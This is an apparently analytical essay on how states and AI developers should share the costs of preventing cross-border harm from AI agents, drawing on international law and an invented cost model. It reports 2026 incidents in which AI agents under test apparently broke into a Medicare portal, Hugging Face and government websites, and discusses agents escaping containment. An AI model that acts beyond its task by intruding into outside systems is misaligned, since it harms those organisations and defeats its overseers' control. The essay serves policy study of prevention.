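The Medicare breach did less damage than the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the most severe event the company had seen, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Hugging Face had to pay for its own response, while OpenAI supplied the $400,000 in credits for METR's inquiry. Because both companies are American, Hugging Face could at least sue in its own country's courts.

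Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had compromised at least three organisations. It did not name them, so outsiders can't tell which countries they are in or what they spent. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

An organisation can incur costs even when an attack fails. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on a US Department of Education website. The hack failed, but the department had to review its systems before it could say so. More than 100 organisations have now received notifications from OpenAI. The company says a notification does not necessarily mean there was a security incident, but each recipient still has to check.

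Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal agencies and at state government websites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. It is similarly unclear who was behind attempts on a Canadian government website. If nobody can establish which company ran an agent, a rule that the developer pays cannot be applied, and the government that owns the website bears the cost. Better records at OpenAI would help only if the agents were OpenAI's.

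The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the July tests, is a government body. British taxpayers funded both the tests that caused the problem and the pause and tighter controls that followed. A levy on developers might have paid for better containment at the institute, but a liability rule that named only developers would have left anyone the agents harmed without a claim against the institute.

| Incident | Who ran the agents | Costs to those affected | Costs to the developer or tester |
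|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Australia: investigation, repair, moving data, reviews, loss of the portal | Part of the log review, briefings, new network controls, promised credits |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face: its own response | Log review, credits for METR's inquiry, paused training |
| Three or more organisations, disclosed in July | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Review of transcripts, paused training and evaluations |
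| US government websites | OpenAI in some cases, uncertain in others | Checks of the systems, even where the attempt failed | Part of OpenAI's log review; Transluce did its own investigation |
| UK AISI's runs, July | UK AISI | Not disclosed | British taxpayers: paused evaluations, tighter internet access, monitoring |

These incidents are not a representative sample. Outsiders know about most of them because a developer searched its own records and published what it found. A company that kept poor logs or never looked would appear to have a clean record and would have spent nothing on a review. OpenAI's search is also unfinished. It had notified "dozens" of organisations by 25 September and more than 100 by 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search reaches back only to November 2025. The damage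 in Australia may also have been modest largely because of luck, since the agent was looking for statistics and the portal held no patient records. The same conduct on a hospital's live system could have cost far more than OpenAI's entire review.

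## What international law says about paying for prevention

No treaty settles how Australia, the United States and OpenAI should divide the cost of preventing another Medicare breach. Under general international law, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other countries. This rule is much clearer about which state owes that care than about who pays for it.

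### The duty to prevent harm

Two cases are the usual authorities for what international lawyers call the no-harm rule. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the US state of Washington, and the tribunal held that Canada had to make sure the smelter did no further damage there. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

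The duty requires due diligence, so a state can meet it and still fail to prevent the harm. The International Law Commission's (2001) commentary on its articles on prevention describes the standard as the care "expected of a good Government". More dangerous activities require more care, and a government must keep up with changes in technology. A rich state with developed institutions must do more than a poor one, though every state must do some monitoring. If another state complains, the state of origin carries the heavier burden of proof.

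A government can't use gaps in its own law as an excuse. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, the United States complained that Britain had let the Confederacy obtain warships from British shipyards during the American Civil War. Britain replied that due diligence meant only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal seems to have preferred a broader American definition, and the tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to strengthen weak laws. By the same reasoning, a government that lacks the legal power to stop a dangerous AI test may have to give itself that power.

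The duty also covers harm that private companies cause. After an accident at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to show due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry, which made it responsible for that failure rather than for Sandoz's actions.

The commentary also sets out who pays by default. The operator, whoever runs the activity, pays for prevention to the extent that it is responsible for the operation. The state pays for the systems needed to regulate the activity, including monitoring. For AI, that would mean the developer pays for its tests and containment, while the government pays for an institute that can check them. An affected state could cite the Institute for Progress's estimate of a shortfall in CAISI's budget as evidence, though not proof, that the United States was not taking enough care.

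The International Court of Justice restated the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate change obligations. It held that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty, requires them to use all the means at their disposal to keep activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system. Because the danger is grave, the Court called for a stringent standard of due diligence. It added that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and that a state can be responsible even when many others contributed to the damage.

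The opinion is not binding and does not address AI. Its reasoning about private companies would apply fairly easily to AI, since nearly all the leading developers are private. It is less clear that the stringent standard would apply, because the Court could rely on decades of agreed climate science, while AI researchers still disagree widely about how dangerous their systems are.

### The 2001 articles, step by step

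The Commission's 2001 articles set out a procedure for meeting the general duty. They apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. This risk includes both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disastrous harm. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer would have known at the time, so an activity still counts as risky when a developer underestimates the danger of its own model.

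The commentary offers some guidance on the hypothetical case from the first section, in which Canada, Estonia and Singapore could each be the state of origin of a test that harmed a hospital in Chile. The International Law Commission treats territory as the dominant test of jurisdiction, which makes it hard for Singapore, where the agent ran, to deny that it has a duty. Where several states have jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply with the articles, jointly when appropriate, so Canada and Estonia could not leave the matter to Singapore.

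Article 3 requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm, or at least to minimise the risk (text published by the Centre for International Law). Article 6 requires the state to authorise risky activities in advance, and it also covers major changes and activities already under way. If Canada followed Article 6, its developer would need a licence for a dangerous test and possibly a new one before connecting the test to the internet. Canada could withdraw the licence if the developer broke its terms.

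Before authorising an activity, the state has to consider an assessment of the harm that the activity could do abroad (Article 7). According to the commentary, operators normally carry out these assessments, and the state names an authority to evaluate them and accepts responsibility for that authority's conclusions. This is close to pre-deployment testing in which the developer pays for the tests and the government pays to check them. An evaluation that considered only threats to the state's own security would not be enough.

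AI complicates this step because testing a system can itself lead to an escape, whereas studying how a chemical plant might pollute a river does not pollute it. Canada would therefore have to treat some tests as risky activities that need their own authorisation, based on a simpler assessment of whether the containment will hold.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state of origin must notify the states at risk and send them the information behind the assessment (Article 8). It must then wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. That wait is reasonable for a dam that will take years to build, but for an AI model it could cost more than all the testing. For the earlier hypothetical model that earns $1 billion a year, a six-month delay would lose or postpone about $500 million in sales. The state of origin would also have to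 notify a very large number of states, since a model on the open internet can reach almost any country.

Notification might not reveal much either. Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and the details of a model's hacking ability could qualify on both grounds. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can.

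In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify states at risk "without delay". OpenAI waited 29 days after finding the Medicare breach before giving notice. Because the duty falls on the state, the United States could comply only if it first required developers to report such incidents to it.

Under Article 9, any of the states concerned can ask for consultations on preventive measures. The states at risk have a right to a genuine discussion but no veto. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, though it still has to take the others' interests into account. Under Article 11, a state that has not been notified can ask for notification if it documents reasonable grounds for its concern. During the consultations that follow, it can ask the state of origin to reduce the risk or, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Chile could hardly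 have documented such grounds, because it would have had no way of knowing about a private test in Singapore.

### What Article 10 says about the bill

The consultations are supposed to produce an equitable balance of interests, and Article 10 lists factors for the states to consider, two of which directly concern money. The list is open-ended, and the Commission did not rank or weight the factors.

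Article 10(d) refers to how far the state of origin and, "as appropriate", the state at risk "are prepared to contribute to the costs of prevention". "Prepared" suggests a willingness to pay, and nothing else in the articles obliges a state at risk to pay anything. The International Law Commission explains that "as appropriate" puts the two states on different levels. Negotiations start from the principle, which the Commission derives from Article 3, that the operator or the state of origin bears the cost. A state at risk that contributes usually does so because it wants more protection than the state of origin has to provide.

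A state at risk therefore has no duty to contribute, but it can offer to do so as part of a bargain. If it offers to share the expense, the state of origin may reasonably be expected under international law to adopt a more effective and more expensive measure. Suppose Canada already makes its developer spend $10 million on containment, as much as a good government would require, and Chile wants a second monitoring team for another $2 million. Canada could reasonably decline to make the developer pay for the team, but it would find it harder to refuse if Chile offered the $2 million.

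But if Canada had required only $1 million of containment, Chile could answer that the missing $9 million was never its responsibility. The commentary supports Chile here, since an offer to contribute does not reduce the cost-effective measures that the state of origin must take. The outcome depends on which measures are required and which are extra. For many industries, accepted international standards help to settle this, and the commentary treats them as a necessary reference point. No comparable agreement exists on how much testing and containment an AI model needs, so a state of origin could describe almost any expensive safeguard as an extra.

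Under Article 10(e), the states are to consider "the economic viability of the activity in relation to the costs of prevention". According to the commentary, prevention should not cost so much that the activity becomes unviable. A large AI developer would struggle to use this argument against ordinary testing, which costs a small fraction of what it spends on training. A non-profit group that releases a small model for free might have a better case. A six-month wait could also threaten a developer's business if its rivals did not have to wait, although losing a lead is different from being unable to operate.

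The same factor covers whether the activity could be done elsewhere, by other means or in a safer form. Moving an AI test to another country does little if the model can still reach the internet, unlike moving a chemical plant away from a border, which can protect the neighbours. Changing how the test is run can reduce the risk much more. OpenAI's switch to stored copies of web pages suggests that at least some of its research could have been done without live internet access.

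Article 10(f) may weaken the position of states that have no AI rules of their own. It takes into account the standards that the state at risk applies to similar activities at home, because it might be unreasonable for a state to demand much more care from a foreign government than from its own companies. The commentary adds that this comparison is not conclusive, and that a highly developed state of origin may have to meet its own higher standards. Still, Australia would probably negotiate from a stronger position after passing the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027.

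### Why the polluter-pays principle does not settle it

The polluter-pays principle looks like a simpler answer, and the Commission says its thinking on contributions is in line with it. The principle comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects* (1972) defines it to mean that the polluter should pay for pollution measures "decided by public authorities", and that the price of the polluter's goods should reflect the cost. The aim was partly to protect trade, because a factory whose government pays for its filters can undercut a foreign rival that buys its own.

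This definition allocates the cost of the measures a government chooses but does not require the government to choose enough of them. If a state requires nothing of its AI developers, they can comply fully with the principle and spend nothing on containment, so the duty to act has to come from the no-harm rule.

The introduction to the OECD's 1972 principles lists transfrontier pollution, meaning pollution that crosses borders, among the matters they "do not cover". The same list includes exceptions to the polluter-pays principle and the possible problems of developing countries, so it looks more like a list of issues left for later than a decision that polluters need not pay for harm abroad.

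The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) advised governments not to help polluters pay for pollution control through subsidies or tax advantages, as a general rule, but it did not mention transfrontier pollution. The OECD adopted a separate text on that subject the same day. The International Law Commission cites that text in support of a duty to notify and consult other countries before starting an activity that might pollute them.

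The 1974 recommendation allows some public funding. Governments may support experiments with new pollution-control technology, and they may help an industry through a limited transition if the industry would otherwise face severe difficulties. By analogy, a government could fund research into better ways of containing AI agents without breaching the principle. Paying a profitable developer's routine security costs would be much harder to justify.

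An escaped agent is more like an accident than like steady pollution. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1989) applies the principle to accidental pollution from hazardous installations. Under it, operators should pay for reasonable measures that the authorities introduce to prevent accidents. The general budget normally funds the authorities' own work, but they may charge hazardous installations special fees, for example for detailed inspections or an emergency plan for a particular site. Operators may pool some of the financial risk through insurance or a common fund.

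A government could copy most of this for AI by charging developers for inspections of their test environments. But the 1989 text has no legal force for AI, because OECD recommendations are not legally binding and this one covers only fixed installations that handle hazardous substances, excluding nuclear and military ones. It works through each country's domestic law and does not cover compensation to victims for their economic losses. Like the two earlier recommendations, it deals with what an operator owes under its own government's rules, not what one state should pay another.

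In 2004 an arbitral tribunal considered whether the polluter-pays principle binds states generally. The Netherlands and France disagreed about the final accounts for money that other Rhine states had paid France to keep salt out of the river, and the Netherlands relied on the principle. The tribunal accepted that the principle is important in treaties, where its effect varies, but did not regard it as part of general international law. Three years earlier, the International Law Commission had called the principle's precise application to duties of prevention "contested". In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice listed equity and precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of states' duties, but did not list polluter-pays.

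Australia therefore could not present the principle to the United States as a binding rule. It would do better to rely on due diligence, which leads to much the same default. The state of origin has to ensure that prevention happens, and no one else has a duty to fund it. The United States could then recover the cost from its developers or pay it from taxes.

### The argument that states must regulate AI

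All of this assumes that the duty of prevention applies to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, makes the fullest argument that states must regulate AI. Its argument concerns the risk of human extinction from AI, and is based on the precautionary principle and the human right to life rather than the Commission's articles.

The three professors begin with the precautionary principle, under which a state should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. The principle arose in environmental law, and states have since written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The professors argue that it now extends to dangerous technology in general. They also rely on the right to life, which requires a state to protect people from threats as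 well as to refrain from killing them. Private developers have no direct duties under human rights law, but their governments must regulate them.

A state's duty to protect life can cover threats that are not certain or immediate. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says the duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats". In a case against Australia, it considered dangers from sea-level rise that were 10 to 15 years away, although it did not find that Australia had breached the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, and it requires states to have rules on their licensing, operation, security and supervision. If running an AI laboratory is a dangerous activity in this sense, its government needs similar rules.

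*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* leaves the form of regulation open and does not propose how to divide the costs. But it argues that developers should have to prove their products safe before putting them on the market, because they hold most of the relevant information. Developers would then have to pay for whatever tests the proof required. The International Court of Justice, however, declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, and the paper concedes that interpreting precaution to require such a reversal lacks sufficient international support.

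The legal status of precaution is also uncertain. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general international law, and at least one scholar has argued that, outside particular treaties, it applies only to the environment. Critics of AI regulation add that AI's benefits are concrete while the risk of extinction is speculative. The professors reply by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and well-known critic of strong forms of precaution, who accepts that regulators should allow a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

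The right-to-life argument is strongest for disasters and weakest for the harm that AI tests have done so far. An agent that copies files from a statistics portal does not threaten anyone's life. Enforcement is also a problem, because most leading developers are American and the United States has long rejected the view that its duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights extend to people outside its territory. An Australian patient would therefore have little hope of enforcing the right to life against the United States.

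### How well the no-harm rule fits AI

The no-harm rule does not depend on a threat to life, so it may be more useful for ordinary intrusions. One difficulty is that the 2001 articles bind states only where they reflect customary law, because the UN General Assembly took note of them but did not turn them into a treaty. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, recounts their history.

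Parts of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The International Court of Justice has confirmed the duty of prevention and held that a state must assess a project that risks significant transboundary environmental harm. In 2015 it found that Costa Rica had broken this rule by building a road along a river on the border with Nicaragua without an assessment, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Costa Rica did not have to pay Nicaragua for the breach. The case for treating the six-month waiting period and Article 10's list of factors for balancing states' interests as custom is much weaker, so the provisions most relevant to cost are the easiest for a state to ignore.

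The requirement of physical consequences is a more serious obstacle. The International Law Commission included it to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy, but the commentary goes further than that purpose required. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality "in response to a natural law". Stealing a file fits this description poorly, even though the file is stored on a physical disk. An agent that shut down a foreign power station would fit it better, because people would lose heating and lighting.

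According to the commentary, the articles cover the risk that a weapons store might explode by accident, but not the risk that someone might decide to use the weapons. An AI system that escapes from a test or malfunctions after release resembles the explosion, while misuse by a criminal resembles the use of the weapons because it depends on another person's decision. If this comparison is right, the articles support a duty to pay for containment more clearly than a duty to test for capabilities that criminals could exploit.

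The customary rule may be broader than the articles. The Commission limited its project to physical consequences partly to keep it manageable, and did not say that states are free to cause other kinds of harm. The Corfu Channel judgment refers to acts that violate the rights of other states, and interference with government computers could be such an act.

The harm must also be "significant", which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious, with a real and objectively measurable effect. Many data intrusions, probably including the Medicare breach, would not meet this threshold. An affected state could reply that the threshold applies to the risk an activity creates and not just to the damage from one incident. If a developer runs many agents with live internet access, the chance that one of them will seriously damage a hospital or a bank may be significant even if most intrusions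 are trivial. According to the commentary, views of what is significant also change over time. A government may come to value the security of its data more highly than it does now.

Foreseeability is also in dispute. A state of origin does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. The United States could argue that in June 2026 nobody would have expected an agent with a question about skin medicines to break into a foreign government's website. But a state also has a continuing duty to find out which activities are risky, so it can't use ignorance as a defense if it made no effort to find out.

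States argued about a similar problem while the Commission was drafting the articles. Developing countries feared that they would have to answer for plants that foreign companies controlled. Pemmaraju gives the example of the gas disaster at Bhopal, India, at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. In 1989 the then special rapporteur proposed that a state of origin should have duties only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy many developing countries. Governments that host rented servers could make the same complaint today. Singapore may have no practical way to see what a foreign customer is testing, while Canada can at least question its own developer.

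The law on cyber operations offers a way to avoid the requirement of physical harm. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a legal study by independent experts, treats this as a binding duty of due diligence where the operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. The Netherlands and Germany accept that due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Britain and Israel have doubted whether enough state practice exists to establish such a rule. Britain's doubts matter here because Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute are in London.

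Even if every state accepted the duty, it might not lead them to fund much testing. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state must act against a harmful operation once the state knows about it, but does not have to take general precautions against operations nobody has planned yet. On that view, a government would have to help stop an agent already attacking a foreign network, but would not have to require containment before a test began. The 2001 articles are much stricter, since they require authorisation and an assessment in advance.

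The gap between the two narrows as evidence builds up. A government that has read the 2026 disclosures knows that an AI system being tested on its territory can reach computers abroad, so it would find it much harder to call the next escape unforeseeable.

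## How cost rules change what a developer spends on prevention

International law leaves much of the cost open to negotiation, so states could divide it in many ways. Some divisions would lead a developer to do more testing and containment, while others would only move money between countries. A simple model of the developer's spending helps to distinguish them.

### A model of one developer

A developer spends x on prevention before it runs a risky test or releases a system. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes harm worth L, with a share h occurring in the developer's home country and the rest abroad.

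The expected cost to the world is x + p(x)L, the spending on prevention plus the expected harm. A developer liable only for harm at home expects to pay x + p(x)hL. The best x for the world minimizes the first sum, but the developer will choose the x that minimizes the second.

In an invented example, an accident causes $1,000 million of harm, 20% of it in the developer's home country. The developer can choose one of four levels of prevention. Amounts in this table and the next are in millions of dollars.

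| Spending on prevention | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Cost to the world | Cost to a developer answerable only at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 6% | 60 | 70 | 22 |
| 30 | 3% | 30 | 60 | 36 |
| 60 | 2% | 20 | 80 | 64 |

The best level of prevention spending is $30 million. Raising spending from $10 million to $30 million avoids $30 million of expected harm, while raising it from $30 million to $60 million avoids only another $10 million. But the developer gets only a fifth of these savings. The first $10 million of prevention would save it $8 million, so it spends nothing, and people abroad face $80 million of expected harm.

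The example generously assumes that the law in the developer's home country makes it pay for all the harm it does there. If the law doesn't, the developer has even less reason to spend on prevention.

### Six ways of paying

The next table shows what the same developer would do under six rules. In the last three, the developer is still liable only for harm in its own country, and the states at risk give it money.

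| Rule | Developer spends | Developer's cost | Cost to everyone else | Cost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer answers for harm at home only | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| The developer is liable for all harm | 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The same, but the developer has only 300 in assets | 10 | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| States at risk reimburse 80% of its spending | 30 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| States at risk reimburse all its spending | 60 | 4 | 76 | 80 |
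| States at risk pay it 24, whatever it does | 0 | −4 | 104 | 100 |

Full liability leads the developer to choose the level of prevention spending that minimizes the world's total cost, because the developer then faces the same costs as the world. Reimbursing 80% of the spending has the same effect when the developer bears a fifth of the harm. The developer then also pays a fifth of the prevention, so its total cost is one-fifth of the world's at every level of spending and is lowest at the same level.

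Reimbursing all of the developer's prevention costs works out worse than reimbursing only part of them. Prevention is then free for the developer, so it buys the most expensive kind to reduce its remaining liability a little further. The states at risk pay $60 million and still face $16 million of expected harm, which leaves them only $4 million better off than if they had paid nothing.

The lump sum equals the $24 million that the states at risk would pay under the 80% rule. But the developer receives it whether or not it contains its AI system, so it keeps the money and spends nothing on prevention.

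One formula covers all six rules. If the developer bears harm B after an accident and others reimburse a share s of its spending on prevention, it behaves as if it paid for all its own prevention and bore harm of B/(1 − s). In this example, it will spend $10 million once this effective harm passes $250 million, $30 million once it passes about $667 million, and $60 million once it passes $3,000 million. When B is $200 million and others reimburse 80% of spending, the effective harm is 200/0.2, or $1,000 million, the same as under full liability. A lump sum doesn't change what the developer spends on prevention, because it affects neither B nor s.

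A developer's spending on prevention depends on who pays for the next unit of it and who bears the remaining harm, not on each party's total bill. The developer takes the same precautions under full liability, where its expected cost is $60 million, as under 80% reimbursement, where its expected cost is $12 million. An even split of prevention spending, which many negotiators would probably find fair, gives a figure of $400 million, and the developer would stop at $10 million.

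Any reimbursement rate between about 70% and 93% leads to the right choice in this example, but only when combined with liability at home. A developer with no liability anywhere would have to pay a fifth of the cost of prevention for no benefit to itself, so it would still spend nothing.

### If governments fix the amount first

Governments could also agree on a level of prevention, require developers to meet it, and then negotiate who pays. d'Arge and Kneese (1980), in *State Liability for International Environmental Degradation*, compared several rules for dividing the costs of pollution that crosses a border. Under a control-cost rule, which is a cross-border version of the polluter-pays principle, the source pays for the agreed controls but not for the harm that remains. Under a full-cost rule, the source pays for both. Under a victim-pays rule, the affected state pays for the controls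 and bears the remaining harm.

If governments can enforce $30 million of prevention in the invented example, the total cost to the world is $60 million under all three rules. The control-cost rule leaves $36 million with the developer's country and $24 million abroad. The full-cost rule leaves all $60 million with the developer's country. The victim-pays rule leaves that country with $6 million, the expected harm at home, and the states at risk with $54 million. Making those states pay for all the prevention does not raise the total here, because the developer no longer chooses how much to spend.

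d'Arge and Kneese accept that such rules can be equally efficient, and differ only in how they distribute income, if firms, workers and capital cannot move between countries. Once they can move, the rules have different effects. A victim-pays rule raises profits in the polluting industry, so new firms enter it and the source country ends up with too much of it. The control-cost rule has a milder version of the same fault, because firms still don't pay for the remaining harm.

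The same thing can happen with a single AI test. Suppose the test is worth $40 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else, but costs the world at least $60 million even with the best precautions. It shouldn't go ahead, and a developer under the full-cost rule would cancel it. Under the control-cost rule, the test would cost the developer $36 million, so the developer would run it. Under the victim-pays rule, the developer would be even more willing to run it. A subsidy can therefore make each test safer and still increase total harm by making more tests worthwhile for developers.

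Safety tests complicate this because they often protect people other than the developer. If the same test would also reveal a fault that could cost foreigners $50 million, the world gains from running it. Making the developer fully liable without paying it for that benefit would wrongly stop the test. This benefit, which has no real counterpart in pollution, is a reason to treat a test that produces safety information more generously than a release that produces sales.

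Victims also have less reason to avoid losses if they know they will be fully compensated. D'Arge and Kneese therefore favour a modified full-cost rule, in which the source country taxes its own firms for the harm they do abroad but doesn't pass the money on to the victims. They suggest that states might find this easier to accept than a rule requiring payments between governments.

In the invented example, a tax equal to the expected harm abroad would lead the developer to spend $30 million. But its country would then bear $36 million in prevention and domestic harm, compared with $20 million if it did nothing. The tax doesn't change that total because it stays within the country. A government would accept the extra $16 million only if it had a legal duty to do so or got something in return.

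### Spending that outsiders can't check

The reimbursement rule works only if the states at risk can see what they are paying for. Otherwise they face moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost and can't observe the effort. Suppose the developer relabels $30 million of ordinary computing as containment. It then collects $24 million as a lump sum that doesn't depend on its precautions. If it takes none, it comes out $4 million ahead, whereas honest prevention would have cost it $12 million.

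The developer gains $16 million by cheating, so its expected loss from an audit must be greater than that. If auditors catch one false claim in four, the developer must lose more than $64 million when caught, including the $24 million it has to return. A loss that large may be hard to impose across a border, and AI makes auditing harder because the same logs, security staff and computing can serve both containment and ordinary business.

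Delay causes the opposite error because it produces no invoice for other states to reimburse. If delay made up a third of the cost at each level of spending, and the states at risk reimbursed 80% of the rest, spending $30 million would cost the developer $20 million in total, including its remaining liability. Spending $10 million would cost it less than $17 million, so it would choose that. An honest developer can therefore spend too little on prevention even when most of its invoiced costs are reimbursed.

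Under liability, no one has to check the developer's spending, because the developer pays for the harm if its precautions fail. But the developer must be able to pay. A developer with $300 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it treats a $1,000 million accident like a $300 million one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In the example, the developer needs about $667 million in assets before liability leads it to the best level of prevention.

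Doubt about who caused the harm has much the same effect. If victims can trace and prove only half of all accidents, a developer with ample funds expects to pay for $500 million of harm instead of $1,000 million, and it too spends only $10 million on prevention. A court could correct for this by doubling the damages, but this works fully only if the developer has enough assets to pay the doubled amount. The largest AI companies could easily pay for an accident of this size. A small testing company that runs their models might not be able to, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

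Liability is the better choice when the developer is rich, the harm is limited and victims can trace it to its source. Reimbursement may work better when a court could never collect damages, provided that someone can verify the developer's precautions.

### Paying a developer to be less dangerous

A developer paid to reduce a hazard may want the hazard to be larger at the start. d'Arge and Kneese call this "pollution for profit" and warn that a country might exaggerate its future pollution to be paid for limiting it, especially since polluting material may be cheap to produce.

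Suppose the states at risk offer the developer $1 for every $1 of expected harm abroad that it prevents. If the developer spends $30 million on prevention instead of nothing, the expected harm abroad falls from $80 million to $24 million, and the states pay $56 million. This gives the developer the right incentive, but it also gives the developer the whole benefit. If the developer persuades the states that the initial chance of an accident was 15% instead of 10%, the expected harm abroad appears to fall from $120 million to $24 million, and they pay $96 million for the same precautions.

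An AI developer could, without lying, plan a test with unnecessary live internet access and then accept money to use stored web pages instead. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it never meant to run the riskier version.

When the source pays, an affected state also has a reason to overstate its losses. d'Arge and Kneese consider this less dangerous than a polluter's threats, because a polluter can carry them out, while an affected state can't punish anyone who refuses its demands.

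Payments to a developer for prevention should be measured from what due diligence already requires, not from what the developer says it would do without them. But states haven't agreed on how much AI testing due diligence requires.

### Whether states could simply bargain

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people affected by a nuisance can often settle it between themselves. Reynolds, in *Why Don't States Implement the Polluter Pays Principle?*, illustrates this with a power station whose soot interferes with a laundry next door. The law might let the power station emit soot, or it might give the laundry a right to clean air. If the two can bargain easily, whoever values the right more will end up with it under either rule, and the law will determine only who pays whom.

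The invented example gives the same result for AI. Suppose first that the developer is free to choose how much to spend on precautions. Raising that spending from nothing to $30 million would increase its total cost by $16 million, from $20 million to $36 million, and make the states at risk $56 million better off. Both sides would therefore gain if the states paid the developer between $16 million and $56 million on condition that it took the precautions.

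If the states at risk instead have the right to insist on the maximum of $60 million, the developer can pay them to accept less. Reducing spending to $30 million would save the developer $28 million and expose foreigners to an extra $8 million of expected harm, so the developer can offer the states between $8 million and $28 million to agree. The parties reach $30 million from either starting point, but the states at risk end up much richer if they start with that right.

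This kind of deal can work better than a rule that only lets the source stop the harmful activity. d'Arge and Kneese imagine that salt from farms in Arizona harms far less productive farms downstream in Mexico. If the only way to reduce the salt is to stop farming some land in Arizona, both countries could gain by keeping that land in use and compensating Mexico.

They also see some practical merit in letting victims pay. No international authority has to enforce the arrangement, and the affected state has a reason to gather information. The amount it offers is also evidence of how much the harm matters to it, which would otherwise be hard to measure. But they note that most people would find the arrangement unfair.

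An AI developer and the states at risk may never strike this bargain. They would have to negotiate before anyone is hurt, when the states may not know that a test is planned. The developer also knows much more than the states do about its model and precautions. Negotiations could also delay the release. The bargain in the example is worth $40 million to the two sides together. At the earlier invented figure of $19 million a week in lost sales, a delay of little more than two weeks would wipe out that gain.

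If bargaining is likely to fail, the starting rule matters a lot, because the parties may never move away from it. Reynolds cites the legal scholar Robert Cooter's advice that the law should then give the right to whoever probably values it more. In the example, the precautions are worth $56 million to the states at risk, and going without them is worth $16 million to the developer, so the starting rule should require the developer to spend the $30 million.

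Reynolds applies the same reasoning to states, which have unusually high bargaining costs. He thinks the existing duty of due diligence, which lies between a right to pollute and a right to be free of all pollution, is relatively efficient. The same duty could be relatively efficient for AI, because states would not have to negotiate over ordinary precautions each time. They would first have to agree what those precautions are.

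### Many states at risk

The bargain is even harder to reach when the harm abroad would be spread over many countries. Suppose eight states would share it equally. Each gains $7 million if the developer takes the precautions, and the developer wants at least $16 million to take them. No state would pay that alone. Three could split the payment and still come out ahead, but the other five would get the same protection for free, so nobody pays if every state waits for others to do it.

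This is free riding, and d'Arge and Kneese think it makes a victim-pays rule especially fragile. They expect many states to agree more readily to receive money than to pay it. An AI system on the open internet could harm people almost anywhere, so nearly every state is a potential free rider.

Prevention can be easier to fund when the harm is unevenly distributed. If one of the eight states stood to gain $28 million, half of the $56 million total, it could pay the developer by itself and still come out ahead. A large country with a lot to lose may therefore protect small ones without meaning to, as Britain does when its institute tests American models.

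If states can agree to set up a fund with compulsory contributions, those that join can no longer save money by waiting for others to pay. Only states that stay out of the agreement can still free ride.

### Rival developers and rival states

A cost rule that works for a single developer can fail when developers compete. Suppose that spending $30 million on prevention instead of $10 million delays a release by a few days and shifts $5 million of profit to a rival. The developer may well spend less to avoid that loss, even though the money is mostly a transfer between companies and so shouldn't change the best level of prevention.

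Under full liability, the developer saves $10 million overall by spending $30 million instead of $10 million, so it would accept the loss of $5 million. Under 80% reimbursement, it saves only $2 million and would cut its spending rather than accept the loss. Reimbursement reduces both costs and benefits to a fifth of their size, so the ranking of the options stays the same, but a much smaller outside pressure can reverse it. This is a serious weakness in an industry where companies race to release models.

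A requirement that applies to every developer reduces the pressure to skip precautions, since no company gains a lead by doing so. But it has to cover the rivals that create this pressure, and some of them may be abroad.

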